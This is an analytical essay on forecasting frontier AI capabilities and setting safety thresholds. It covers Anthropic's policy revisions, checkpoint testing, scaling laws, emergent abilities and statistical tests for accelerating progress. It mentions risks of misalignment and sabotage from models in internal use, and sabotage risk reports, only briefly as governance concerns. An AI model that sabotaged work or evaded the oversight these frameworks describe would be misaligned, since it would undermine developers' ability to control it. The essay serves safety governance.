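Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible adaptation unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for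 them. Anthropic publishes such a log, so outsiders can judge its reasons for the longer interval and the missing buffer.

The February 2026 rewrite went further, replacing triggers for testing with deadlines for publishing reports. Anthropic said it changed its approach because of a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a reason against promising to pause even if rivals continue, but it is a much weaker reason to drop fixed test triggers, since a company can test its models often without falling far behind.

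Under the July 2026 version, a report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the public's information can be seven months old just before the next report is due. In seven months, effective compute increases 3.6-fold if it grows ninefold a year, and 13-fold if the exponential growth rate is twice that, or 81-fold a year.

Extra analyses reduce this gap. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

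Outsiders also have less information for estimating preparation time. Anthropic now publishes its plans for safeguards in a roadmap, but GovAI, an AI governance research institute, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

### Testing during training, before internal use and before release

A developer that tests only finished models can miss the point during training when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose its best model is exactly at the alarm level, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute before the threshold, and the next model will use ten times as much. If ability rises smoothly during the run, the new model crosses the threshold about 60% of the way through. In a five-month run, the company would then have a dangerous model for two months without knowing it.

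To prevent this, developers can test checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase would run a test 40% of the way through this run, while there was still time to stop. Anthropic planned to use checkpoints this way in 2025. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, staff would monitor any new model during pretraining and pause training once it matched the existing model's capabilities. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit the next training step to less than the usual fourfold increase.

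METR's template requires a developer to write a safety case before the next round of training begins. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training will not take the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards. METR proposes that a third party approve the safety case.

Checkpoints from pretraining are hard to test well because they have not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools reliably. Later training can add a great deal of capability, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. A developer can briefly train the checkpoint further before testing it, or allow for those later gains in the elicitation term. Otherwise, a low score halfway through a run is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

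Some companies use light tests at checkpoints to decide when to run more thorough ones. According to METR, Microsoft runs a first set of tests during and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months. Only models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment. The European Union's Code of Practice also calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which a company can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of users with access.

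Google DeepMind reviews various checkpoints after a post-training run (the further training that follows pretraining). Staff look at a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of the early warning tests. The company guarantees a full assessment only before a new model's first external deployment, and it may make an exception for low-risk deployments, such as release to a small group of trusted testers.

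Testing before release can be too late for theft, sabotage or automated research, which don't depend on a public launch. If employees use a model for three months before the company tests it for release, the test interval has to include those months. In the worked example with four-month doublings, this would lower the alarm level from 25 hours to about 15.

California's law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. This provision doesn't require them to test a model before their staff start using it.

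### The cost of false alarms

With a lower alarm level, the alarm goes off more often when no danger is near. In the worked example, a developer that allowed for both fast growth and a twofold error would set its alarm at 3.1 hours. If growth stayed slow and the measurements were accurate, a model would pass that level 20 months before reaching the threshold, a year earlier than necessary. During that year the developer might pay for security it didn't yet need and run filters that block legitimate biologists. In 2025 Anthropic tried to limit the second problem by promising to choose, among interim safeguards that met its safety criteria, those that changed customers' experience least.

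After a few false alarms, a company will want to raise the alarm level. Google DeepMind allows this if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the level is reasonable when closer testing has narrowed the error margin or shown that growth is slower than expected. A false alarm alone doesn't justify it, because an alarm with a proper margin should usually go off early. Without new evidence, raising the level is the kind of token change that Bostrom warned about.

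Poor tests can also keep a company in a state of alarm for a long time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Such a report is much less of a burden than a pause, so a company can require one at a much lower level of capability.

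## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

A single large training run can use up a whole safety buffer, so a developer needs to predict roughly what its next model will be able to do before training it, and write the prediction down. Once the results are in, it is easy to draw a trend line through almost any score. If a new model scores 80% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, nobody can call this unexpectedly fast growth unless someone predicted a lower score beforehand, say 45% to 60%.

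### From computation to loss, and from loss to scores

The usual method is to train a series of small models and extrapolate in two steps, first from compute to pretraining loss and then from loss to a benchmark score. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes software for cleaning training text, uses this method to compare datasets without training a full-size model on each.

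The formula for the first step is called a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor that no amount of compute can get below, and the analyst chooses E, A and α to fit the small models' results. A more detailed version separates the model's size, N, from the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The second step uses an S-shaped curve, because scores on a test start at the level of guessing and flatten out near the top:

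score = b + a ÷ (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

The guessing score is b, the highest possible score is b + a, and L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between them. A larger k makes the curve steeper.

Suppose that E is 0.6, A is 0.4 and α is 0.1, with compute counted in multiples of the smallest model's. The test has four options per question, so b is 25% and a is 75%, and the curve has an L₀ of 0.85 and a k of 50. These invented values give:

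| Compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.918 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.852 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.800 | 94% |

The loss falls smoothly, while the score hardly moves and then rises sharply. An analyst who had trained only the two smallest models would know almost nothing about L₀ or k, because both models are on the flat part of the curve. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a developer most wants to predict a dangerous ability while its models still lack it.

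The second step also magnifies small errors in the predicted loss. If the third model's loss turned out 0.01 higher or lower than predicted, its score would be 51% or 70% instead of 60%.

Analysts can estimate part of this uncertainty. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve for each benchmark, following a method Meta used for Llama 3, and refits the curves many times on resampled data. The spread of the resulting predictions gives an error range. This range is reliable only if both formulas are right and the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones.

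### Where the predictions go wrong

The first step fails when the training recipe changes. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and that after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year. Extending the old trend by a year would have given a loss about 0.134 too high. In the invented example, a smaller difference in loss separates a score of 27% from one of 94%. The old trend was over time, however, and OpenAI may have departed from it by using much more compute, better methods or both. A scaling law that used the actual compute might have predicted the loss more accurately.

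As *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, the second step assumes that the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the relationship between the two is logistic. The average can easily mislead, because two models could have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting punctuation and the other at predicting the results of sums.

Giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a task can make predictions of a model's performance much more accurate. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) used a small model to learn the weights. The typical prediction error fell from about 15 percentage points to 4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 27 points to 8 on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, weighting all tokens equally worked slightly better.

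Success in predicting performance on one benchmark is weak evidence that the same method will work on another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Performance in the other 61% of cases may still be predictable, since a trend can be regular without being linear.

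How well a formula fits past results is a poor guide to how well it will predict larger models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted several formulas to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on larger ones. Formulas that predicted scores directly from compute were more accurate on the larger models, even though two-step formulas often fitted the smaller models better. Each extra step makes it easier to fit noise in the data.

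All of these methods are worst at predicting gains from reinforcement learning. Even when two models have the same pretraining loss, reinforcement learning can create a capability gap as large as the one it created between GPT-4o and o1.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the typical chart, in which performance stays trivial as compute grows and then rises sharply at a point that researchers didn't know how to predict.

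In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued in reply that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

Their argument is easiest to see with a task of 20 steps in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰:

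| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, a tester who runs the task 100 times has a 92% chance of seeing no successes, and would probably record the ability as absent. Raising per-step success from 90% to 99% lifts success on the whole task from about 12% to 82%. A gradual improvement in reliability at each step can therefore produce a sharp rise in success on the whole task.

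A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of a model's scale. If the benchmark reports only whether the score is above the pass mark, the result goes from 0 to 1 in one jump.

The word "mirage", which Schaeffer and colleagues used for this explanation, makes it sound more reassuring than it is. An attacker who needs all 20 steps gains little from a model that usually fails at one of them, so the all-or-nothing score is the better measure of danger, and that score really does rise from 12% to 82%. The explanation does help developers anticipate the rise, because they can track single steps and see them improve long before the whole task succeeds.

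Some jumps also remain under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested training checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

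Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This makes part of the problem easier, because a scaling law can estimate when a model will reach a given loss. It doesn't help with an ability that no model has shown yet, because nobody knows the loss at which it will appear until some model gets there.

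A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes another kind of jump. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the runs can split into two groups, one that learns an ability and one that doesn't. If 2 runs in 10 learn it at one size and 7 in 10 at the next, the average score rises gradually, but almost no individual model has partly learned the ability. A developer usually trains only one model at the largest size, so even with a perfect forecast of the average, it wouldn't know whether that model would learn the ability.

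The 2023 argument probably explains many of the jumps in the early charts, particularly on tasks that require long, exact answers, but it is not a reason to expect every dangerous ability to arrive gradually.

### Getting an earlier warning

Finer-grained scores are the most direct application of the argument, but they can mislead on multiple-choice tests, where a model is right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. For example, a model's probability for the right answer might rise from 30% to 40% while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%. The finer score improves, but the model's answer goes from right to wrong. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this step from probabilities to a chosen answer as one reason the abilities of leading models have remained so difficult to predict.

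The same paper tests how early such signals are useful. It uses only checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, when about 18 times as much compute has been used. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, that increase would take roughly 16 months. But predicting the later part of one training run is easier than predicting the next generation of models, because the data and methods stay the same.

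Testers can also look for rare successes. If a model solves a task 4 times in 10,000 attempts and its successor solves it 40 times, an ordinary test of 30 attempts will probably show zero for both, but the success rate has risen tenfold. If it kept rising at that pace, the next model would succeed 4% of the time. This estimate is rough, because with only 4 successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 10,000. The method also needs a task that a computer can run and mark cheaply, so it suits finding software flaws much better than laboratory work.

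Developers can also fine-tune small models on the task, which can bring out an ability that a model of the same size doesn't show without fine-tuning. If one model needs 10,000 examples to learn the task, a larger one needs 1,000 and a still larger one needs 100, a model one or two sizes above that might need hardly any. The developer has to write the examples, which for a weapons task means putting together a dangerous training set. The developer may also think a model has learned the skill when it has only learned the answer format.

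A developer with too few large models of its own can pool results from several companies. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. It then forecasts agents' benchmark scores by using release date to predict Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and using Elo to predict the score.

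Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the beginning of 2026, general agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was fairly close. Because the two forecasts differ by 33 points, a prediction is of little use unless it specifies how hard testers will try to elicit the model's capabilities. Pimpale and colleagues cautioned that they had not accounted for recent gains from letting models compute for longer.

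Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any such warning is reliable. Developers usually watch for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if precursors exist, tests can measure them, and the gap before the dangerous ability is long enough for someone to notice. A single change, such as a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

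They are right that nothing guarantees the order, but some orders are more reliable than others. A model can't complete a 20-step task without being able to do the steps, but it could become skilled in the laboratory without first scoring well on a biology exam. A surprise is also less serious if the danger is misuse, because the developer can still find the ability after training and decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the danger is the model's own behaviour, training it and using it internally may already be unsafe.

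### What forecasters expected of 2026

People have also predicted AI progress by judgment, and most of them recently guessed too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

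| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

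Todd's two forecasts in the table date from August 2025 or later. They were higher than most other people's, but still missed by a wide margin within about a year.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, partly because of a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new ideas.

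*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, by contrast overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace it described. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months. The scenario was still among the more accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue.

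Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it barely shows on the chart.

Choosing the wrong trend causes larger errors in longer forecasts. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold in a year. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, cites METR's estimate from November 2026 that they double about every 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year.

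These misses are not fully independent. Someone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once, so the record is closer to one large error than to four. Forecasters won't necessarily be too low again, and they have not been too low about everything. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A developer setting an alarm level should calculate the lead time from the faster of two plausible trends rather than from their average.

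### What nobody can yet predict

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, argues that falling loss has been a reliable sign of new abilities, and expects further abilities that will change the field when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. But KIberblick reports that Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities these will be and says that perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

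A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from 47% to about 50%. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach the range in five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. The loss curve therefore gives a rough date for new abilities, but that date depends heavily on the trend, and nobody can say what the abilities will be.

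Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Staff learned what the model could do by using it. A developer that expects its next run to enter a loss range where new abilities may appear can schedule a pause there and give specialists in many fields time to try out a checkpoint, since it can't write a proxy test for an ability no one has identified. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar burst of results as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

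## Detecting that growth has become faster than expected

When a new model beats its forecast, growth may have sped up, or the developer may have had one good training run. The developer can usually tell which from the next few models, because they should also beat the old trend if growth has sped up. But waiting for them leaves less time to prepare, so the developer should decide beforehand how much evidence it will need before it treats a speed-up as real.

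### Fitting one line, then two

The developer starts by writing down the baseline trend, including the scale, the models that count, and the first and last dates of the period. The choice of period can change the result. On Epoch AI's index, models that don't reason give a baseline of 6 points a year, so "twice the baseline trend" is 12 points, which the industry has exceeded since reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models give a baseline of 14, which raises the threshold to 28. A baseline that moves with the data is worse than either. If growth rises by 30% every year and the developer compares each year only with the last, growth is always 1.3 times the baseline and never reaches twice the baseline, although it more than doubles in three years.

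The analyst then fits a straight line to all the results, on a scale where steady growth is straight, and after that two lines that meet at a break date:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The slope is b before the break date t₀ and b + c after it. A computer tries every possible break date and keeps the one that gives the smallest errors.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero gives back the single line. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for the extra freedom:

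BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of quantities the analyst had to estimate. The description with the lower BIC is preferred. A single line has two estimated quantities, and the joined lines have four because they add a slope and a break date. With 20 models, the joined lines have the lower BIC only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 26%. With 10 models, they must reduce it by more than 37%. The penalty for the extra quantities may still be too small, because the analyst has picked the best of many break dates, so a slightly lower BIC is only weak evidence for the joined lines.

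Finally, the analyst removes each model in turn and repeats the fit. If the break disappears when one particular model is removed, it reflects only that model. The newest model needs the closest check because it is the last point in a short series and can change the slope considerably. Even if the break remains, removing a model can change the slope. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the frontier rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an average of 14.9 points a year between those two models. Starting with o1, three months later, gives 13.4 points a year.

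### How long a doubled rate stays hidden

The following numbers are invented. A developer gets one result a month, and its baseline is 0.25 doublings a month, which means a doubling every four months. Each result has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Then the growth rate doubles, and an analyst fits a line to the new results alone. The uncertainty in its slope is:

standard error = noise × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

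After four results, the standard error is 0.22 doublings a month, so the increase of 0.25 is only 1.1 standard errors.

| Results since the change | Size of the increase in standard errors | Doublings so far | Doublings expected at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4 | 2 |

Analysts often require a deviation of two standard errors, which a steady trend exceeds by chance about 2% of the time in any one test. If the growth rate doubles, the deviation reaches that threshold after six results on average. By then capability has doubled three times instead of one and a half times. A sixfold safety buffer covers only 2.6 doublings, so the model would have used it up before the evidence was convincing. Chance is also as likely to make the new trend look flatter as steeper, so the test would detect the faster growth by the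 sixth result a little more than half the time.

Real series are usually sparser. With a result every two months, it takes four results to pass two standard errors, by which time there have been eight months of growth and four doublings. A better test that halves the noise in the monthly series only cuts the wait from six months to four.

### Running sums

That calculation throws away something the developer knew, which is where the old trend would have put each new result. A running-sum test uses it. The statistician E. S. Page devised the method, also known as CUSUM, in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After every result, the developer updates one number:

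new sum = max(0, old sum + deviation − allowance)

The deviation is how far the result lies above the baseline. The allowance is the amount of deviation that the developer has decided to ignore each time. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a set limit. During steady growth, subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of weak models doesn't offset a later speed-up and hide it.

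In the invented series, let the allowance be a quarter of a doubling. Once the rate has doubled, the results lie on average 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 doublings above the baseline, and the sum goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.5. The developer chooses the limit by weighing false alarms against delay:

| Limit | Average time between false alarms | When a doubled rate passes it, with average luck |
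|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | about 3 years | fourth result |
| 2 doublings | about 28 years | fifth result |
| 3 doublings | more than 200 years | sixth result |

The delay grows slowly here because a faster trend moves further from the baseline every month. If the first response to an alarm is only an extra round of tests, a false alarm every three years does little harm and the lowest limit makes sense. A developer that would immediately halt a training run might prefer a higher limit, even if it means waiting another month.

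The figures in the table are accurate only if the developer knows its baseline exactly, which it never does. If the true rate had always been 0.27 doublings a month instead of 0.25, the gap between the results and the baseline would widen a little each month, and the sum would pass two doublings after about 27 months even though growth had not sped up. Errors that persist from one model to the next, such as a flawed task that stays in the test set, also make false alarms more common than the table shows. A running sum is therefore most useful as a first alarm, which the developer can then check with the two-line fit.

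### The shorter doubling time of METR's horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known case of a trend that sped up. METR's estimate of their doubling time fell from about seven months in 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026, which makes the newer trend line 1.9 times as steep on a logarithmic chart.

Even that ratio may be too low, because the seven-month figure includes models from 2024 and early 2025, when growth had already picked up. A baseline that ended in 2023 would probably be slower. However, Epoch AI fitted a break to the same measure and found an increase of only 40%, equivalent to the doubling time falling from seven months to five. Both analyses show a speed-up, but if a developer had set its rate threshold at 1.5 times the baseline, growth would have crossed it in the first analysis and not in Epoch AI's.

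Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to have caused the change. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and that uncertainty about human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time still stayed within 10% (about three weeks) of METR's figure, whereas the speed-up has shortened it by more than three months.

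The newest part of METR's trend line is the least certain, because METR had so few long tasks. Its November update added some that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But changing the test set can itself change the line's slope where an analyst is looking for such a change. To check for this, analysts can run some older models on the new tasks and compare old and new models on the same set.

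The doubling time also comes from tasks with clear answers. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested these skills because automated AI research would need them, but a few low scores are not yet enough to show whether progress on them has sped up.

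Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the benchmark trend misrepresents real work. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks with horizons that others had extrapolated from capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period for comparing growth rates, as the invented series shows, but the finding is still a good reason not to assume that progress on everyday research has sped up as much as progress on METR's tasks.

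### Epoch AI's four measures

The most careful of these tests is the April 2026 comparison in which progress sped up on three measures but not on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Others had a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, or a slope that kept increasing.

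Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted later results, as well as how well they fitted past ones. It fitted each curve to its own index's results up to June 2024, predicted the later results, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error in predictions for the following six months. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that has only fitted noise, since such a curve tends to predict later results poorly.

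Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third gave the best score so far for each day, and a fourth joined the records with straight lines so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. To see which results were fragile, Epoch AI reran the analysis after removing one model at a time or, in the daily versions, a tenth of the days at a time. A curve stayed on the list of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

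Two separate lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived, best predicted the three measures that sped up. A single line best predicted WeirdML, but WeirdML's short baseline could hide a break in the trend, just as a short run of new results does.

Despite the three positive results, Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate, because on any one measure several other accelerating curves predicted about as well. Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and then settled at a new pace, while an exponential curve would mean that the pace is still rising. The difference matters to a developer calculating lead time, but the data up to April 2026 could not reliably distinguish the two.

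Later results favour the steady pace, at least on Epoch AI's own index. In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave the rate as 14 points a year. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in early February and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model released by the start of August scored higher. The best score therefore rose 6.3 points in six months, or roughly 13 a year. If the rate had doubled in February, the best score would have been about 170 by August, well above Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. A 30% increase in the rate would have led to a score of about 165, which is within that interval, so an increase of that size can't be ruled out.

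### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in February 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the trend, which fall by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, a ratio of 7.1. Techkoll reports that METR has since widened this estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even the lowest figure is well above a threshold of twice the baseline, so the uncertainty matters much more for predicting what comes next than for detecting the change.

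The ratio is very sensitive to errors in the old, slower rate, because dividing by a small number magnifies them. OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have made the old rate look too low, though it can't have caused a break in 2026. If the new tokens are 3% longer and OpenAI made no correction, the loss per token would be about 0.027 too high from GPT-4o onwards, which is more than a year of progress at the old rate. Correcting for this would raise the old rate to roughly 0.03 a year and cut the ratio from seven to about five.

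The series of 13 models may also provide fewer than 13 independent results. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, probably because they share most of their pretraining. If so, they are closer to one result than to three, and counting them separately makes the flat stretch look better established than it is.

The small size of OpenAI's test set matters less because every model was tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. But codebases are repetitive, and a newer model could do better on the held-out files because it trained on more of the code around them. Its loss would then fall without an equal gain in general ability. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement but doesn't rule it out. The size of the break supports that view, because several distortions would have to act in the same direction to produce a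 ratio of four.

A more plausible objection is that the loss did fall, but that this doesn't mark a new trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied these accumulated improvements in a few increasingly large runs over the next five or six months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

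The losses fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, from February 2025. So two months after the break, OpenAI had only returned to its level of more than a year earlier. Over the whole period, loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 roughly three and a half years later, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice the slow rate and just over a quarter of the fast rate.

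The next models should help to show whether this is a burst of catching up or a lasting change of pace. At the fast rate, loss would fall by another 0.08 in six months, from 0.76 to 0.68. At the long-run average, it would fall by about 0.02. But a developer can't wait to find out before acting, because both would use up the safety buffer equally quickly. The answer will affect how much buffer the developer needs afterwards.

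Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That also fits the idea that OpenAI had more catching up to do, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster too.

The capability indices show no matching break. Until someone tests METR's explanation for this mismatch, the loss series is good evidence that OpenAI's models improved at prediction much faster in 2026, but poor evidence that the finished models' overall ability grew seven times as fast.

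### Jumps, release dates and hidden models

A single jump can look like faster growth. Suppose a model's score rises by one point a month, apart from one extra jump of three points, so that six monthly results are 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. A straight line fitted to all six rises by 1.8 points a month, although growth was one point a month before and after the jump. An analyst who suspects a jump can estimate its size as part of the fit. With only a few results after the suspected jump, however, a large jump and a small change in slope may fit about as well as no jump and a large change in slope.

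This ambiguity affects Anthropic's index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's capabilities had advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had argued against a jump alone. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with different sets of models, and a jump with the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. Both versions show faster growth, but only METR's estimate reaches a threshold set at twice the earlier rate.

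Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also thought that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it in full might not have ended the dispute. Trend lines also can't show whether AI itself caused the speed-up.

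Release dates can distort a trend even if every score is exact. Suppose a company finishes training two models a year apart, and releases the first six months after finishing it and the second two months after. Only eight months separate the releases, so progress looks 1.5 times as fast as it was. A company that begins to hold its models back for longer will seem to slow down. Developers can avoid this distortion by plotting scores against the date training ended, but outsiders rarely know that date.

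Unreleased models cause a related problem. Cotra and Denain left an internal OpenAI model out of their fit. Mowshowitz points out that its loss is even lower than that of GPT-6.2, the last released model in the series. A chart of released models therefore lags behind the company's best models, and growth could speed up several months before the chart shows any change.

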